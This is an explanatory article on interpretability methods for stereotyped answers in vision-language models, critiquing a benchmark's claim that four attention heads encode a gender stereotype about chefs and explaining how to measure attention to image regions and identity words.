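# Attention-Head Analysis of Stereotypes in the Text Decoder of Vision-Language Models

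## Attention heads, image tokens and stereotyped answers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many of the questions users ask these models are about people, and the answers can follow stereotypes. In *VIGNETTE*, a benchmark of more than 30 million synthetic images, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three open models choose between two people for a role. The models' choices varied with the people's age, looks, nationality and religion.

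Some researchers look for the cause of stereotyped answers in the model's attention heads, small units that move information from one part of the input to another. If a head puts a lot of weight on the word "man", or on the part of a picture that shows a man's face, a researcher may conclude that the head encodes a stereotype. This section is about whether that conclusion follows. Judging that requires knowing what a head computes, how a picture gets into a model built for words, and what makes an answer stereotyped.

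The running example comes from Raj and colleagues. A picture shows a man and a woman cooking in similar kitchens, and the question is "Who should I hire as a chef?"

### From the picture to the decoder

The picture goes first to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder divides the picture into a grid of square patches and produces one vector for each. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, a 24-by-24 grid gives 576 vectors, none of which is a word. Some represent patches of the man's face, some represent patches of the woman's, and many represent tiles and saucepans.

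A connector then fits these vectors to the text decoder, the language model that reads the input and generates the answer. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual connector, a small network called a projector that converts each patch vector to the same length as the decoder's word vectors. Each converted vector is called an image token and represents one patch inside the decoder. The image tokens and the question's tokens then form a single sequence. In LLaVA, this sequence starts with the image tokens, apart from any opening instructions.

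### What a head computes

The decoder is a stack of layers. At each position in the sequence it holds a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of its feed-forward block

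The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information from the image that affects the answer must pass through at least one attention head.

At each position the head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under that entry. To see how strongly position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key:

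s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, for which *ViCA* (2026) lists 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, d is 128. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

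The sum stops at i because of the causal mask, a rule that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. A position can attend to itself and to what came before it, and to nothing else. Finally the head averages the values using these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W:

output(i) = (a(i, 1) v(1) + … + a(i, i) v(i)) W

Suppose a position can attend to only three others, with made-up scores: a patch of the man's face (2), a patch of the woman's face (1) and a saucepan (0). The attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. The weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the sequence is useful, so a large weight on the man's face means only that it scored higher than the alternatives. What the head writes into the residual stream also depends on the values and on W, so two heads with identical weights can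 write entirely different things.

Because the image tokens come before the chef question, the causal mask lets information pass from the image to the question but not back. The vectors at the image positions are therefore the same whether the question is about a chef or a nurse. If changing the role changes the answer, the change must arise at or after the first word that differs.

Zhang and colleagues traced how information moves through LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen positions, nine layers at a time, and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the question to the image in roughly the first five layers lowered that probability by about 60% on average. A second, smaller drop came around layer 10, where the patches showing the relevant objects mattered most. In the middle layers, the information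 then moved from the question's words to the last position, where the answer begins. Blocking direct attention from the last position to the image made little difference in most tasks.

Those questions were about doors, beds and dogs, and all had a right answer, so the model may not process a hiring question the same way. If it does, information from the picture reaches the answer mostly indirectly, through the words of the question. A map of how the last position attends to the two faces would then miss most of the picture's influence on the answer.

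### Two ways of feeding in the image

The LLaVA family dates from April 2023. It began as a language model fine-tuned on image-and-text instructions that GPT had generated, according to the *LLaVa* documentation on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All versions put image tokens in the same sequence as the words. One softmax covers both, so more attention weight on a face patch leaves less for the other tokens, including words like "chef".

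Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, released in September 2024, keeps image patches out of the text sequence and uses a single placeholder token to mark where the image belongs. According to Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation, separately trained cross-attention layers feed the image encoder's output into an existing text model, Llama 3.1. In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. The remaining layers are ordinary self-attention layers, where text attends to text.

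In Llama 3.2 Vision, only cross-attention heads can attend to patches of the man's face, and only self-attention heads can attend to the word "man". In LLaVA, any head can attend to both. The meaning of a finding such as "this head attends to the man" therefore depends on the model and the type of head.

Training also differs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the underlying design, reports that the developers froze the text model's weights while they trained the vision parts. With that method, any associations in the self-attention heads came from text. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of LLaVA-1.6 trained the whole model, including the decoder.

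| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder layers | 32 | 40 |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 32 |
| Heads in total | 1,024 | 1,280 |
| Cross-attention layers | none | 8 |
| Image vectors | 576 to 2,304 | 1,600 per tile, up to 4 tiles |

The LLaVA figures are from Bi and colleagues and hold for both versions of the 7B model, one built on the language model Vicuna and one on Mistral. For Llama, I used two configuration files from Hugging Face. The first, for a model fine-tuned from the 11B version, lists 40 layers of 32 heads. The second, a copy of the 11B-size configuration, lists the cross-attention layers as 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from 0. In that configuration, the 32 heads in a layer share eight sets of keys and values, four heads to a set, so Llama's heads are less independent than their number suggests.

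Papers refer to heads by layer and number, but some count from 0 and others from 1. "Layer 32" is the last layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B when counting from 1 and does not exist when counting from 0. Under either numbering, layer 32 of Llama 3.2 Vision is a self-attention layer, in which text attends to text.

Both models date from 2024. By April 2025, Meta had changed its design with Llama 4, whose models combine text and image input early in processing, according to Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation.

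### What makes an answer stereotyped

An answer is stereotyped when a person's group influences the model's choice on a matter the group is irrelevant to, and does so in line with a common generalisation about the group. For example, being a man is no evidence of skill as a chef, so choosing the man as the chef because he is a man is stereotyped. A single answer of "the man" is weak evidence of stereotyping, because the model had to name somebody and might name the man for any job.

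Telling these cases apart takes a finer measure than the answer itself. At the last position, after the last layer, the decoder multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, z. A softmax over these scores gives the probabilities. The logit difference compares two candidate answers:

D = z(man) − z(woman) = ln(p(man) / p(woman))

The two expressions are equal because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. At D = 0 the words are equally likely. At D = 2 the odds favour "man" by about 7.4 to 1. The probability of any third word does not affect D. Because the residual stream is a sum, D can be split into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward blocks, apart from a final normalisation.

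If the answer opens with "The", "man" and "woman" should be compared one token later, where either word would appear. Both words should also have the same capitalisation. Zhang and colleagues found that in LLaVA the lower-case form of an answer became likely in the middle layers and was then replaced by the capitalised form, which is a different token. Comparing "Man" with "woman" would therefore partly measure capitalisation.

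The stereotype effect is the change in D when the question names a stereotyped role instead of a neutral one, with the picture and the rest of the wording held fixed:

S = D(chef) − D(neutral)

The neutral version in this example is "Who should I hire as an employee?" The table gives made-up numbers for three imaginary models. The last column assumes that "man" and "woman" are the only possible answers.

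| Imaginary model | D(employee) | D(chef) | S | Likelier answer for chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | man, 88% |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | man, 88% |
| C | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | woman, 62% |

A and B look identical on the chef question alone. A leans towards "man" for any job, perhaps because the word is more common in its training text or because the man stands on the left. That may well be unfair to women, but it isn't a stereotype about chefs. B has almost no preference until the word "chef" appears and moves it towards "man". The word also moves C towards "man", but C still usually picks the woman, so a count of its answers would suggest the opposite of a stereotype.

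S depends on the choice of neutral role, and "employee" may have its own associations, so averaging over several neutral roles is safer than using one. Raj and colleagues use a related measure based on answer counts. They divide the odds that a model selects a group for one activity by the odds that it selects the group across all the other activities, then take the logarithm. This also removes a general preference for a group, but their baseline is the other 74 activities in the benchmark, including ones that are hardly neutral, such as babysitting and repairing a car.

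A positive S is also not enough to show stereotyping if the picture itself favours one person. If only the man wears a chef's hat, a model that leans towards him for "chef" is using evidence from the picture. Raj and colleagues reduce this problem by showing both people doing the same activity, though two generated images of people cooking will still differ in other ways.

### Recognising gender and acting on it

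To answer "the man" sensibly, a model must identify which of the two people is a man. Many ordinary questions, such as "What is the woman holding?", require the same kind of information, and a model without it would perform worse without being any fairer.

*VIGNETTE* tests the two abilities separately. Its factuality questions, about what a given person is doing or which person is doing a given thing, have correct answers. Its decision questions, such as whom to select for a role when both people are doing the same activity, give the model no good reason to prefer either. A third set shows two faces with no activity and has the model choose which person is, for example, honest or competent. LLaVA-1.6 had the best factuality scores of the three models on all eight kinds of identity that Raj and colleagues tested, from age to religion, but it scored poorly on the face-only stereotype questions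 for all eight.

Recognition errors can also look like bias. If a model confuses the two people, its choice of person for a role is weak evidence of what it associates with either one. The models tested in the benchmark were less accurate for some groups than others, and did poorly on Sikh people even when a turban made their identity visible.

For a sample of their images, Raj and colleagues replaced the group names in the answer options with "the left person" and "the right person". Selection rates hardly changed for many identities, but for others they shifted substantially or reversed. The larger changes could mean that the identity words had been driving the choice, or that the model was confusing left and right. Each person's gender is still visible in the image, so gender stereotypes can still influence the answer.

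An attention head that carries information about a person's gender from the face patches to the answer is not by itself evidence of stereotyping. Such a head would be as useful to a model that picks the chef at random, and then has to say whether that person is the man or the woman, as to a model that always picks the man.

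## The claim that a few heads encode a stereotype

*VIGNETTE* mostly studies the answers models give, but Raj and colleagues also examined the models' internals for a small sample of images. They concluded that a few attention heads may encode a stereotype about chefs. If a developer could trace a preference for male chefs to four of LLaVA-1.6-7B's 1,024 heads, switching those four off might remove it.

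### The chef picture

The benchmark covers 167 identities and 75 activities. Raj and colleagues used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of one person at a time, then placed two pictures side by side and lightly blurred the join. Besides the factuality, decision and face-only questions, they asked the models perception questions, such as which of the two people is better at an activity or is struggling with it. The models had to pick from a list of answers.

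Most pairs match a man with a man or a woman with a woman, for example a Hindu man with a Buddhist man. Only the gender category compares men with women. By the paper's count, that category has 75 images in which both people do the same thing, one for each activity. So only one of the benchmark's more than 30 million images shows a man and a woman both cooking, and the case study presumably uses that one.

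A heatmap showed that the average attention between the picture and the answer to the chef question was scattered fairly evenly. When attention was overlaid on the picture, it was stronger on the man's face and body than on the woman's. In layer 32, heads 12, 25, 29 and 30 focused much more on the token "man". Raj and colleagues read the overlay as a sign that the model implicitly associates being a chef with men, and the heads as suggesting "head-level, localized stereotype encoding in text decoders". In the paper's conclusion, they no longer hedge and describe bias as "traced back to specific model components".

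A layer can have a few focused heads and still look even on average. Suppose four of its 32 heads each put 0.30 of their attention on the man and 0.10 on the woman, while the other 28 put 0.05 on each. The gap is 0.20 in the four heads but only 0.025 in the layer's average, which would be hard to see on a heatmap. But the average would also look even if no head consistently favored the man, so the heatmap is little evidence for or against the claim.

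An appendix applies the same kind of analysis to a random sample of pictures, using LLaVA-1.6-7B. The maps highlighted the area around the person's face for running and golf, and cues such as equipment or uniforms for basketball. For chess, the attention spread into the background. A few heads dominated the link between image and text, while others were nearly inactive. The more active heads tended to focus on faces and clothing. Raj and colleagues think this imbalance may explain why the model relies on people's appearance.

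Heads that handle images would probably favour faces and clothes even in a model with no stereotypes, because most questions about a picture of two people are about the people. Faces are also only one clue to identity. When two annotators checked 1,200 of the benchmark's images, one of them cited objects as a clue to the person's identity in 889 images and facial features in only 417.

### What the tool shows

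The maps came from LVLM-Interpret, an interactive program by Intel Labs and Microsoft Research Asia (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024). In a chat window, a user uploads a picture, asks a question and then inspects the attention weights stored while the model wrote its answer. The user can also edit the picture and ask again.

The simplest view shows raw attention. The user picks a word in the answer, a layer and a head, and sees how the weights spread over the image patches. The user can also pick some patches and see how strongly each word of the answer attends to them.

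A relevancy map combines information from many layers. The program passes scores backwards from a chosen output word through the decoder and the vision encoder, so that each image patch gets a single score for its contribution to that word. It then arranges the scores in a grid and stretches it over the picture.

The third view is a causal graph. The program starts with the tokens that have the highest attention weights for a chosen word, which in the published example are 50 image tokens for "yellow" in "The man's shirt is yellow." Using only the last layer's attention weights, an algorithm works out which tokens are still related after accounting for the others, and links them in a graph. It then searches outwards from "yellow" for a small set of tokens that, if masked, should make the model name a different colour. Building the graph involves no experiment on the model, so testing this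 prediction requires masking the tokens. Raj and colleagues do not report using this view. Their appendix shows relevancy maps, average attention and averages per head.

To demonstrate the program, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture of a garbage truck and asked about its door. The model answered that yes, the door was open, or that yes, it was closed, depending on how they phrased the question. The relevancy scores for "open" and "closed" were higher for the text than for the image. When they asked about the man's shirt, the colour word had higher scores for the image than for the text. Editing the shirt to purple or green changed the answer to match, while rephrasing the question made no difference. Tseng, one of the program's developers, describes the truck answers as a case of the model "not looking" at the image in an Intel blog post that shares the paper's title,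 *LVLM-Interpret*. Tseng also recommends the program for finding biases.

The truck example is convincing mainly because the answer changed with the question while the picture stayed the same. That would be good evidence even without a map, and the relevancy scores add a possible reason for the change. The chef case has a map, but Raj and colleagues don't report changing the question or the picture.

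All three views require access to a model's internals, which companies with closed models do not give outsiders. Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 100 paired images of people cooking, but could examine only their answers. These models' choices were also uneven. Like the open models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely chose Chinese or Russian people, but they chose Greek and Italian people much less often than the open models did. These results can't show whether any heads in the closed models behave like the four in layer 32.

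### Layer 32 of which model?

The caption under the chef picture names Llama 3.2, but the appendix with the detailed case study names LLaVA-1.6-7B. The difference matters because layer 32 is LLaVA's last layer and its heads can attend to both the picture and the words, whereas in Llama 3.2 Vision it is a text-only layer followed by seven or eight more layers.

"Focus on the token 'man'" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the heads put a lot of weight on the word "man", for instance where it appears among the answer options, or that they put a lot of weight on the picture when the model wrote "man" in its answer. Raj and colleagues summarise the finding as higher attention "between the image regions and output tokens", which fits the second meaning. The text-only heads in Llama's layer 32 cannot attend to the picture, so LLaVA seems the more likely source of the head result, especially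 as the program's published examples also use LLaVA. The overlay could still come from Llama, as its caption indicates.

If the heads are LLaVA's, they are in the last layer, so no later layer uses their output, and at each position they can affect only the prediction of the next token. If the plotted weights come from the position of "man" itself, the model had already generated "man" when the heads computed them, and they could influence only the token after it, perhaps a full stop. The weights could have affected the choice of "man" only if they came from the position just before it. Raj and colleagues do not specify which position they plotted.

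An overlay from Llama 3.2 has a different problem. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) added up the cross-attention weights over all heads in the 11B model. The same image positions drew most of the attention whichever text token was attending, and the pattern changed little from one cross-attention layer to the next. It was stable enough that discarding about half the image vectors after the first cross-attention layer lowered the model's score on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, only from 72.6 to 72.1.

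A bright patch on the man's face may therefore be just as bright for "who" and "hire" as for "chef". Adding up attention across heads could hide a head that does respond to "chef", so Lee and colleagues do not rule out a stereotyped head. But showing that "chef" drew attention to the man requires comparing the overlay for the chef question with one for the same picture and a neutral role such as "employee".

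### The argument in five premises

Raj and colleagues do not lay out their reasoning step by step. To get from the maps to a stereotype encoded in a few heads, five things have to be true:

1. The heads attend more to the man than to the woman.
2. The difference is due to identity, meaning that he is a man and she is a woman.
3. The heads pass on information about that identity.
4. That information shifts the answer in the stereotyped direction.
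5. The effect is concentrated in these heads, and it arises in the decoder.

The case study gives some support to the first premise, for one picture, and does not test the other four. Raj and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations section, writing that attention maps "offer only partial insight" into which visual cues drive the model's responses. The benchmark's main results don't depend on any of the five premises, because they come from counting answers, which doesn't require finding the heads responsible for the stereotyped ones.

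The paper gives no figures for how much more the four heads focus on the man. It describes their focus as "significantly higher" but reports no statistical test on them, although Raj and colleagues used Fisher's exact test on the models' answers. A test on heads would need many pictures and a correction for the number of heads examined. Without that correction, at the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 32 heads in a layer would pass by chance, and about 51 of the 1,024 in LLaVA. The test would also need the same measurement for "woman", because a head that focuses on "man" when the answer is "man" might focus just as much on "woman" when that is the answer.

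The wording of the question is another source of chance variation. When Raj and colleagues rephrased their decision question in two ways, Llama 3.2 gave the same answer to all three versions only 66% of the time. The case study reports attention for a single wording of the chef question.

Gender may not be the cause of the difference in attention, because FLUX drew the man and the woman separately, so the two halves of the picture are bound to differ in other ways too. Raj and colleagues accept that background, lighting and clothing may influence the models, and say they let these vary because controlling them tightly would make the pictures less realistic. That is reasonable for a benchmark that averages over a huge number of images, but in a single picture the man might draw more attention simply because he is larger or better lit. Swapping the two people's genders while keeping everything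 else the same would be a much better test.

The case study does not examine the four heads' values or output matrices, so it doesn't show what information they pass on. A head that attends strongly to the man's face could be passing on information about his gender or expression, or just that there is a person on the left.

To show that the four heads shift the answer, Raj and colleagues would need to measure the stereotype effect for the chef question and how much of it comes from those heads. They report neither, so the model's preference may have nothing to do with chefs.

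Raj and colleagues' own results are a reason not to assume that a model's stereotypes lead to discriminatory choices. The models stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people heavily on questions about traits, yet often selected them for roles. Raj and colleagues conclude that a model's discriminatory choices "cannot be inferred directly" from its stereotype or perception scores, even though those scores come from its answers about the people it later chooses between. Inferring the choices from attention weights is harder still, because the weights are further removed from them.

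Even if the four decoder heads do push the answer towards "man", hundreds of others might do the same. Removing the four and measuring the stereotype effect again would test this, but Raj and colleagues did not intervene on any heads. Suppose the effect was 1.8 before the removal. A fall to 0.2 would be strong evidence for the claim, provided that removing four other heads from the same layer reduced the effect much less. A fall to 1.7 would mean that nearly all of the effect remains without the four heads.

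There is some reason to expect a small fall if the heads are in LLaVA's last layer. If the chef question works like the ones Zhang and colleagues traced, the picture influences the answer mostly through the question's words, well before that layer. The four heads may then attend to the man's face after earlier layers have largely determined the answer.

Finding the heads in the decoder would not show that the stereotype arises there. Decoder heads use the image information that the vision encoder supplies, so if the encoder already represented the man as more chef-like than the woman, a decoder head could pass that difference on without adding any association. Raj and colleagues compared Llama 3.2's answers with and without images, but that comparison treats the text decoder as a whole and cannot single out four of its heads.

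## Measuring how much a head attends to identity words and image regions

The first premise of the chef argument is that some heads attend more to the man than to the woman. The model computes every attention weight as it runs, but one picture produces hundreds of thousands of weights for each word of the answer. To check the premise, a researcher has to choose which weights to add up and what to compare them with, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

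### From the picture to one number

The researcher first runs the model as usual on the picture and the question, storing the attention weights of every head in every layer. Fast attention code usually discards these weights, so the researcher often has to switch to slower code. When Bi and colleagues measured attention in nine LLaVA-type models, their sequences averaged 650 tokens, 576 of them image tokens. At that length, a model with 1,024 heads produces about 666,000 weights for a single position.

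A head's attention weights form a grid, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. The researcher picks a row, called the query position, usually near the start of the answer.

Next, the researcher outlines each person and works out which image tokens fall inside the outline. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so each of its 576 patches covers 14 by 14 pixels. The researcher must resize the outline in the same way as the picture. The chef picture is two pictures side by side, so if the software crops wide images to a square, it may cut off part of both people.

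Patches on the edge of an outline show part of the person and part of the kitchen, so the researcher also needs a rule for which patches to count. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) drew a box around each character of the text in an image. They kept a patch if its overlap with the box, divided by the total area the two cover together, was above 0.1. This works for characters, which are roughly the size of a patch, but it would fail for people. If the man fills 60 patches, a patch entirely inside his outline scores only 1/60, or about 0.017. A better rule for people is to keep a patch when the person covers, say, at least half of it.

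Finding the tokens for an image region is harder in LLaVA-1.6, the model in Raj and colleagues' appendix, which uses up to four times as many image tokens. Bi and colleagues measured attention to marked regions in LLaVA-1.5 but not in LLaVA-1.6, because they found it difficult to track which tokens belonged to a region.

Attention to identity words is easier to measure than attention to image regions. The researcher lists every place where "man" and "woman" occur in the question and the answer options. If the model splits a word such as "Muslim" into several tokens, all of them count. The researcher then adds up the row's weights over each set of tokens.

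### Mass, share and contrast

Write R for a set of tokens, such as the patches showing the man, and i for the query position. The attention mass on R is the sum of the weights that fall on it:

mass(R) = sum of a(i, j) over every j in R

The mean weight per token divides this by the number of tokens in R, and the share of image attention divides it by the mass on the whole picture:

mean(R) = mass(R) / number of tokens in R

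share(R) = mass(R) / mass(image)

The man-minus-woman contrast is the difference between the two people on any of these measures. For mass, it is:

contrast = mass(man) − mass(woman)

Suppose a head puts 0.24 of its attention on a picture of a man and a woman, and the rest on words. The man takes up 60 patches, which get 0.030 in total, and the woman takes up 48, which get 0.018.

| Measure | Man | Woman | Ratio | Contrast |
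|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.030 | 0.018 | 1.67 | 0.012 |
| Mean weight per patch | 0.000500 | 0.000375 | 1.33 | 0.000125 |
| Share of image attention | 12.5% | 7.5% | 1.67 | 5 percentage points |

The man receives 67% more attention than the woman by total mass but 33% more per patch, because he fills 25% more patches. The two measures can also rank them differently. If the woman filled 40 patches and received a mass of 0.024, the man would still have 1.25 times her total, but she would receive more attention per patch.

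Mass better reflects what the head does, because the head's output adds up the contributions of all the patches. But mass can rise just because the man stands nearer the camera, so mean weight is more useful for studying stereotypes. A claim that a head favours the man is much safer if it holds on both measures.

Ratios can also make a small difference look important. Masses of 0.0030 and 0.0018 would give the same ratio of 1.67, but the two people combined would receive less than half a percent of the head's attention. Even in the original example, 80% of the head's image attention falls on neither person. Spreading that attention evenly over the picture would give the man 10.4% and the woman 8.3%, so the actual shares of 12.5% and 7.5% show a fairly mild preference.

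Comparing attention mass across models is risky because the mass depends on the number of image tokens. With 70 other tokens, a head with perfectly even attention would put 89% of it on the image if there were 576 image tokens, and about 96% if there were 1,500. Bi and colleagues found that almost every head in LLaVA-1.6-7B attended more to the image than in the 1.5 version, and they attribute part of the increase to the extra image tokens. In the cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 Vision, the softmax covers only the image, so the mass on the whole image is always 1, which makes mass and share the same.

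None of these measures distinguishes attention that falls on one object from attention scattered in specks. For that, Kang and colleagues used spatial entropy. They arranged a head's image weights in a grid, marked every patch with an above-average weight, and joined marked patches that touched, including at the corners. If P1 to Pn are the fractions of the marked patches in each of the n resulting groups, then:

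H = −(P1 log P1 + … + Pn log Pn)

A head scores 0 if its marked patches form one block over the man. It scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if they form one block of 60 patches over the man and another of 48 over the woman, and 4.68 if they are 108 isolated patches. A low score means the attention is compact, whatever it falls on, so a head that attends only to a saucepan also scores 0.

### Which row belongs to "man"

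Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, point out that when the decoder produces a word, its input token is the previous word. For example, if the model answers "The man." and each word is one token, the input token at the step that produces "man" is "The".

| Token the row reads | Token the row helps to predict | Answer tokens it can attend to |
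|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The | None |
| The | man | The |
| man | Full stop | The, man |

The attention row for the token "man" is computed after that word has been chosen, so it cannot have affected the choice. If the head attends strongly to the man's image region in that row, it may only be responding to a word by attending to the thing the word names.

Software can label an attention row by its input token or by the token generated from it, so a plot titled "man" could follow either convention. The row has an entry for "man" only if the label refers to the input token, because a position can attend to itself but not to a token that has yet to be generated.

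This helps interpret Raj and colleagues' ambiguous finding that four heads focus on the token "man". If they mean attention to the word, "man" is a column. Attention to "man" could affect the choice if the word is in the list of answer options, which comes before the answer, but not if it is in the answer itself. The natural comparison is with the weight on "woman" in the same row.

If the measure is attention from the identity word, "man" corresponds to a row of the attention matrix and the image patches are the columns. The comparison is then between attention to the man's patches and attention to the woman's, in the row that produces the identity word. It should include pictures where the model answers "woman".

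Even the row in which the model reads "The" may miss some of its use of the image. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models describe photographs and found that when a model produced the "a" of "a horse", it was already drawing on the part of the picture that showed the horse. To test this, they mapped the regions that mattered for each small word, such as "a" or "on", and hid the highest-ranked ones. Hiding the regions for the word that introduced a noun lowered that noun's probability more than hiding the regions for the small words that introduced other nouns.

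The result covers 2,984 nouns in captions that mention at least two objects. On a scale where 0 means the choice of small word made no difference, Wahba and colleagues' own maps scored 0.52 and maps of plain attention weights scored 0.34. If models treat a hiring question the same way, they may partly choose between the man and the woman while producing "The", one row before the row that produces "man".

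Asking for a one-word answer is simpler. Bi and colleagues used counting questions whose answer was a single digit, so they had only one row of attention weights to examine, and no earlier answer words could affect it.

### What averages hide

Averaging over all 1,024 heads can hide a few focused ones, and opposite preferences cancel. For example, two heads with contrasts of 0.05 and −0.05 average to 0, as do two heads that ignore both people. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found that the map averaged over layers and heads was too noisy to locate an object that some individual heads picked out clearly.

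Averaging over answer tokens has the same problem. Gupta and colleagues gave four models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. Attention to the picture was low to moderate while the models wrote "The fruit in the image is", peaked at the name of the fruit, and had fallen by the time they gave the puzzle's answer.

If a model answers the chef question with "The man should be hired as the chef." and each word and the full stop are single tokens, there are nine rows. A head with a contrast of 0.09 in the row that produces "man" and zero in the other eight averages 0.01. A head with a contrast of 0.01 in all nine rows has the same average, although only the first head responds specifically to the choice of person.

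Gupta and colleagues grouped the answer's tokens by role instead of averaging over the whole answer. They averaged over layers and heads, which they acknowledge hides differences between heads. They also subtracted the average attention that each part of the input received across all steps and examples. Without this, tokens that receive heavy attention whatever the model is generating can dominate a plot. In one example, the first token of the sequence received about 0.3 of the attention.

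Subtracting the average helps find the moment when attention to the man rises. It also removes any constant preference for him, so it would be a mistake to use it to test whether a head favours him at all.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well averaged attention to identity words detects biased answers. They used two text-only models, Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B-IT, and questions from BBQ, a benchmark that describes a situation involving people from two groups and asks about one of them, often without giving enough information to answer. When information is missing, the fair answer is that it is impossible to tell, while a biased answer names the person who fits the stereotype.

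Sun and colleagues marked the words for the target group and the words for the comparison group. For each, they averaged the attention from the answer:

A(group) = total attention to the group's words / (layers × answer tokens × group words)

They trained a simple classifier on three numbers: the attention to each of the two groups and the difference between them. The formula sums attention weights over layers but has no term for individual heads, so the weights must already be combined across the heads in each layer.

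This measure was a baseline for their main method, NeuroCogMap, which groups a model's internal features into functional units. They compared both with a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, and with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. The table gives the average AUROC over questions about age, disability, gender and nationality. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen biased answer above a randomly chosen fair one, so guessing scores 0.5.

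| Detector | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to group words | 0.534 | 0.569 |
| Perplexity | 0.883 | 0.733 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| NeuroCogMap | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the detectors worked on finished answers. A probe could score well just by recognising whether the model had named a person or said that it couldn't tell. Detection was also almost perfect for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, and Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that the two kinds of response may be easy to separate.

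But the attention baseline used the same finished answers and still did little better than guessing, so average attention to identity words was a poor sign of a biased answer in these models. A few heads could still have carried a clear signal that was hidden by the averaging. In the same paper, attention was somewhat better at detecting sycophancy, where an answer shifts towards the user's opinion, with scores between 0.560 and 0.675 across three models and two tests. That detector also used the largest weight on the user's opinion and the weight from the last token, which may have preserved more of the signal than averages alone.

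### Choosing heads by their attention

Instead of averaging, researchers can pick out particular heads. Kang and colleagues looked for heads that locate an object described in words, a task known as visual grounding. They used 1,000 pictures with descriptions from the RefCOCO dataset and took the attention weights from the last token of each description. They excluded the first two layers, which tend to behave differently from the rest.

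First, they kept only heads that put enough attention on the image. Most heads put little there. They set the cut-off at the sharpest bend in the ranked values, which was an attention mass of 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each image, they then listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy, and ranked heads by how often each one appeared on these lists. The top two in LLaVA-1.5-7B were heads 24 and 13 of layer 14.

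This procedure never uses the object's true location, so Kang and colleagues could check the result against it. The attention maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Adding up the maps of just three heads was enough to draw a box around the object. On one RefCOCO test set, this three-head method scored 86.5 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 65.0 for the best earlier method that needed no extra training and 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a model trained for the task. The three-head method scored 89.8 on a set of pictures with several people, which is closer to the chef case.

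So a vision-language model can contain heads that reliably attend to the person a text describes. Such a head would attend to the man in the image after reading "man", with no stereotype involved.

Selecting heads by Kang and colleagues' criteria could bias a study of stereotypes. In a picture of two people, a head that attends to only one of them has lower spatial entropy than a head that attends equally to both. Choosing the lowest-entropy heads on the chef picture would therefore favour heads that attend mostly to one person, and this selection would partly account for a large man-minus-woman contrast among them. It would be better to choose the heads on one set of pictures and measure the contrast on another.

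The choice of questions also affects the measurement. In Bi and colleagues' counting task, naming the object in the question activated heads that were otherwise inactive, while drawing a box on the picture changed little. Attention to the picture also differed on other benchmarks, mostly in the first few layers, so they added a measure of how concentrated each head's attention was. Attention to the picture declined towards the final layers, but a few heads in the output layer attended to it strongly again. If the four heads in the chef study are in LLaVA's last layer, their focus on the picture may not be unusual.

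Baek and colleagues looked for heads that read text in images, which they call OCR heads, after optical character recognition. They hid a number or sentence in pages of text, turned the pages into images, and had the model repeat it. A head got credit for an answer token if the token was correct and the head's single largest weight fell on a patch showing the answer:

OCR score = answer tokens credited to the head / all tokens in the answer

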